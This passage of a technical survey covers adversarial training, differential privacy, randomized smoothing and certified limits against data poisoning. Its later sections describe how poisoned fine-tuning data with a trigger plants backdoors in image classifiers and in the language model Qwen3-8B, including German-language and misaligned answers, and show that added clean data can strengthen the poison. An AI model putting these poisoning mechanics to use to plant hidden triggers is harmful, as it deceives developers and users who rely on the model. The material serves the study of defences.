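An attack's success rate can be high even when the bound holds, because a network that fails on every attacked image has no gap between training and test images. The bound also applies only to an average over images from the same source, while an attacker who can choose the starting image may need only one that works.

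### Gradient noise during adversarial training

Kulynych and colleagues tested whether gradient noise, which they had also used to improve group accuracy, reduces robust overfitting. As before, they left out gradient clipping, so the method has no formal guarantee. They adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01.

Without noise, robust accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher on training images than on new ones. Every noise level tested reduced this difference to less than 10 points. Noise with a small standard deviation, 0.0005, also raised robust test accuracy to about the level reached with early stopping. Larger amounts kept the difference small but lowered robust test accuracy.

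Much of the narrowing probably came from lower robust accuracy on the training images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Rice and colleagues, early stopping improved robust test accuracy by about 8 points. If adding noise improved it as much, robust training accuracy must have fallen by at least 12 points for the gap between training and test accuracy to shrink by 20. The lost robustness had not carried over to new images.

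This makes gradient noise an alternative to early stopping, but not clearly a better one. A developer still needs validation data to choose the amount of noise. Kulynych and colleagues tested only one type of network on one small image collection. They suggested that future work test ImageNet, where Rice and colleagues saw the worst robust overfitting.

### Other remedies and the best robust accuracy

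Other methods also try to make the trained network less sensitive to individual training images. *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed smoothing the network during adversarial training, partly through knowledge distillation. Adversarial weight perturbation (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) looks for a small change to the weights that raises the loss on attacked images, instead of changing them at random as gradient noise does, and trains the network to do well despite that change. Kulynych and colleagues compared gradient noise only with early stopping, so their experiment does not show which of these methods works best.

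Rice and colleagues found that training on extra unlabelled images could improve on early stopping, although the results varied greatly during training. Later researchers generated synthetic images for this purpose. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a robust accuracy of 70.69% for a 2023 network trained with such images, compared with 43.21% for a 2020 network trained with a fast, simple attack. Both figures come from RobustBench, a public ranking based on a stronger set of attacks than PGD alone.

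The highest CIFAR-10 figure in the same ranking is 75.28%, for a very large network (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). The ranked CIFAR-10 models date from 2018 to 2024. The early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues reached 56.8% against a weaker attack. Larger networks, more data and other changes have therefore added at least 18 points, more than twice what early stopping gained.

Robust networks are also less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. The best network in the ranking classifies 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average.

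Smaller networks are still becoming more robust too. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that strengthens some of a network's internal signals and weakens others. The add-on raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by about 5 points, but modestly reduced its accuracy on unaltered images.

### Whether private models are easier to attack

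DP-SGD limits the difference between an attack's success rate on training images and on new ones, but it does not determine how high either rate is. Researchers disagree about whether private training makes attacks more successful.

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, tested a broad range of attacks and found that models trained with differential privacy were less robust than non-private ones. Zhang and Bu (2022) argued that private models can be robust, sometimes more so than non-private ones, if developers choose the training settings well.

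*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) offers one explanation for lower robustness, which is that clipping and noise slow training and leave less smooth boundaries between classes. Xu and Chen (2026) offer two more in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, based on a simplified image network. The noise makes the network learn random patterns unrelated to the classes. It also makes the weights larger, so the same small change to an image can shift the network's internal signals further.

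The theorem gives an upper limit on the loss under attack. This limit grows with the noise, but that does not prove that the loss itself grows. In the experiment on artificial data, noise did reduce robustness, but only for some classes and groups.

Xu and Chen's results on real images are harder to interpret. At ε = 3, a private network classified 58% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 3% under attack. The table has no non-private network for comparison, so it doesn't show whether privacy contributed to the drop. Ordinary networks trained without adversarial examples also do very badly under attack. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 97% and 95%, but they fell to 86% and 1% when Xu and Chen shrank the digits by adding a wide border. Robustness therefore depends heavily on the images as well as on the privacy settings.

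The choice of attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. PGD relies on the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If that gradient is close to zero or points in unhelpful directions, PGD may miss a harmful change. Researchers call this gradient masking, and Boenisch and colleagues found that badly chosen settings for private training can cause it. Attacks that do not need the model's gradients can reveal the weakness.

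A weak attack can fail equally often on training and new images, so a small gap between the two does not show that the attack was strong. Developers therefore need to try several kinds of attack, and claims that private models are robust deserve little weight if they rest on PGD alone. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings and automatically checks that they have converged. One of the four, Square Attack, does not use gradients.

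Adversarial training can in turn weaken privacy. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites a study of six adversarial defences, all of which made membership inference more successful. For example, someone could attack a photograph and guess that it was in the training set if the model still classified it correctly. The noiseless network of Kulynych and colleagues had robust accuracy 30 points higher on training data than on test data, so this guess would have an advantage of about 0.30.

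Adversarial training and DP-SGD are difficult to combine in practice. Adversarial training creates altered copies of each image, and DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each training example, which is already slow to compute.

### Noise added to the input

Randomized smoothing also uses random noise, but adds it to the input when the model makes a prediction. The model classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Unlike distributional generalization, this method can guarantee that small changes to a particular image won't change the answer.

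Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation s, and the model assigns a share p of the noisy copies to the correct class, with p above one half. An attacker moves the original image by a distance r, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its colour values. Telling the new noisy copies from the old ones is then the same guessing game as in Gaussian differential privacy, with μ = r/s. The share for the correct class can therefore fall no lower than

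Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This stays above one half as long as r is less than s × Φ⁻¹(p). With s = 0.25 and p = 0.9, for example, no change smaller than 0.32 can alter the answer, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

The guarantee comes entirely from the noise in the input, so it holds whether or not training was private. DP-SGD protects against changes to the training data but guarantees nothing about changes to a new image. Private training may even make certification harder. Xu and Chen cite 2024 work by Wu and colleagues, who found that DP-SGD makes the loss less smooth, so certifying private models requires a specially adapted form of smoothing.

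### How many poisoned examples stability can withstand

In a poisoning attack, someone alters part of the training data. Interpolating models are easy to attack this way because they can repeat the attacker's wrong labels on new inputs, just as they repeated the random noise in the cat experiment.

A stable training method limits the damage from poisoned training data. If changing one training example moves the distribution of trained models by at most Δ in total variation distance, then changing k examples moves it by at most kΔ, since the changes can be made one at a time. For example, suppose a model trained on clean data would misclassify a certain photograph in 2% of training runs. If Δ = 0.05, an attacker who changes five examples can raise that rate to at most 27%.

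The limit becomes empty once kΔ reaches 1, because a probability cannot change by more than that. An interpolating method has a stability of 1, so for such a method a single changed example is enough. For a method with a Gaussian privacy curve there is a tighter limit. Changing k examples multiplies μ by at most k, so the distance is at most

2Φ(kμ/2) − 1.

This never quite reaches 1, but it soon comes close. The table uses the earlier values for CelebA, which has 162,770 training images.

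| ε | Δ | Changed examples at which kΔ reaches 1 | Changed examples at which the Gaussian limit reaches 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | about 85 | about 130 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 11 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 6 | 9 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 2 | 3 |

Even at ε = 0.1, which is very strong privacy, the simple limit is empty once an attacker controls about 0.05% of the images.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove a limit that suits attackers with a measurable goal. Let the cost be a number, zero or higher, that measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. If δ is zero, then

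average cost after k changes ≥ e^(−kε) × average cost on clean data.

To divide the cost by τ, the attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε examples. At ε = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least 7 changes and reducing it to a tenth takes at least 24. At ε = 1, the minimums are 1 and 3. The attacker can never reduce the cost to zero, but this last guarantee holds only when δ is zero.

Ma and colleagues also attacked two simple private training methods, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds noise to the finished model. The attacks succeeded when the attacker could change enough examples, but they did less damage than the theory allows. Private training may therefore protect better in practice than the theory suggests, although a stronger attack might do more damage.

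All these limits assume that the attacker can only change data, not send harmful updates as a corrupted participant in joint training can. Boudou and colleagues cite a proof that, in joint training, combining privacy noise with protection against such participants creates extra training error that neither creates alone.

### Dividing the training data

A developer can limit the effect of poisoned data without differentially private training. Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training set into N separate parts, trains one model on each and outputs the most common prediction. Each changed example affects only one part, so R changes can affect at most R models. Suppose 70 of 100 models label a photograph "animal" and 20 predict the next most common label. An attacker must alter at least 25 training examples to change the result, even if every model fits all of its training labels.

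*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) connects this method to stability. If one picks a model from the N at random, R changes move the distribution of its outputs by at most R/N, which is the limit kΔ with k = R and Δ = 1/N. However, each model learns from only a small part of the data, which usually makes it less accurate.

The paper also covers backdoor attacks. In such an attack, someone poisons the training data so that the model misbehaves when a new input contains a certain trigger, such as a small mark on an image. The attacker thus changes both the training data and the new input. Partitioning limits the effect of the first change and noise on the input limits the effect of the second. For a given ε, the combined δ is

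R/N + (1 − R/N) × δ of the input noise.

The first term is the chance of picking a model whose training data the attacker changed. The second covers the other models, which only the altered input can affect. The researchers certified predictions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 this way, both with partitioning and with DP-SGD. Certifying with DP-SGD requires training many models to estimate how often each answer occurs.

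### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data sometimes dilutes the effect of poisoned examples, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which poisoned examples have little effect until someone adds clean ones.

Their simplest experiment uses a small network that already recognizes MNIST digits. The researchers fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network then classified 9.8% of new, patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, this rate rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%.

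In the poisoned images, the patch always appears with a digit from 0 to 4, so either could explain the label "7". In the added images, these digits appear without the patch and are not labeled "7", which leaves the patch as the explanation.

Clarke and colleagues found the same effect when they fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B. In one test, they instructed another copy of the model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for prompts containing a certain user name. The lists contained no German, yet a model trained on them together with ordinary lists for other users began to answer that user in German. A second test used outdated bird names, which can make a model write as if it were the 19th century. A third used examples of cheating on tasks, under a prompt that asked for cheating.

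| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in a 19th-century style | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |

In the first three rows, the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. In the last row, the total stayed at 970 examples, and the higher rate occurred when only 20% of them were poisoned. The behaviours remained rare without the trigger.

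A simple regression model reproduces this pattern. Let w be the weight that training gives to the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and v the weight it gives to the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, training minimizes

n_p(1 − w − v)² + (a + q × n_c)w² + cv².

The first term is small if the task and the trigger together explain the poisoned examples. The constants a and c penalize changes to the original model, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. In an ordinary conversation the trigger appears without the task, so only v matters. Solving for it gives

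v = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, so training attributes the behaviour to the task unless clean examples prevent it. With their illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give v = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises v to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated to the task, q is 0 and they have no effect. Their model does not explain one experiment in which 50,000 poisoned examples created the backdoor without any clean data.

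As with emergent misalignment, distributional generalization does not cover these backdoors, because patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 appear nowhere in the training data. New patched images of 0 to 4 do resemble the poisoned training images, and the network almost always classified them as 7, with or without the clean data.

Other studies have found different effects of clean data. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean text. In a 2023 study of training on human preferences, by contrast, poisoning less than about 5% of the data did not create a backdoor that worked on every prompt. Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, fine-tuned on data built for the purpose, so it is unclear how often the effect they found occurs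 in ordinary training.

The effect is still a problem for developers who test a suspicious data set by training a model on it alone. The test could find nothing, even though the same examples would create a backdoor when mixed into a larger data set. Removing the trigger from the poisoned examples eliminated the effect in all nine versions of the German experiment that the researchers tried. They suggest removing or standardizing features that identify where data came from, such as special templates, but have not tested this as a defence.

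The limit kΔ holds for any mixture, because stability does not depend on what the other training examples are. But keeping kΔ below 1 with 250 poisoned documents requires Δ below 0.004. This is very strong privacy, with an ε of about 0.008 when δ is zero, even if each document counts as a single example. For VaultGemma, Google's privately trained language model, the estimated Δ is 0.13, so kΔ exceeds 1 after eight changed sequences and the limit no longer gives any information.
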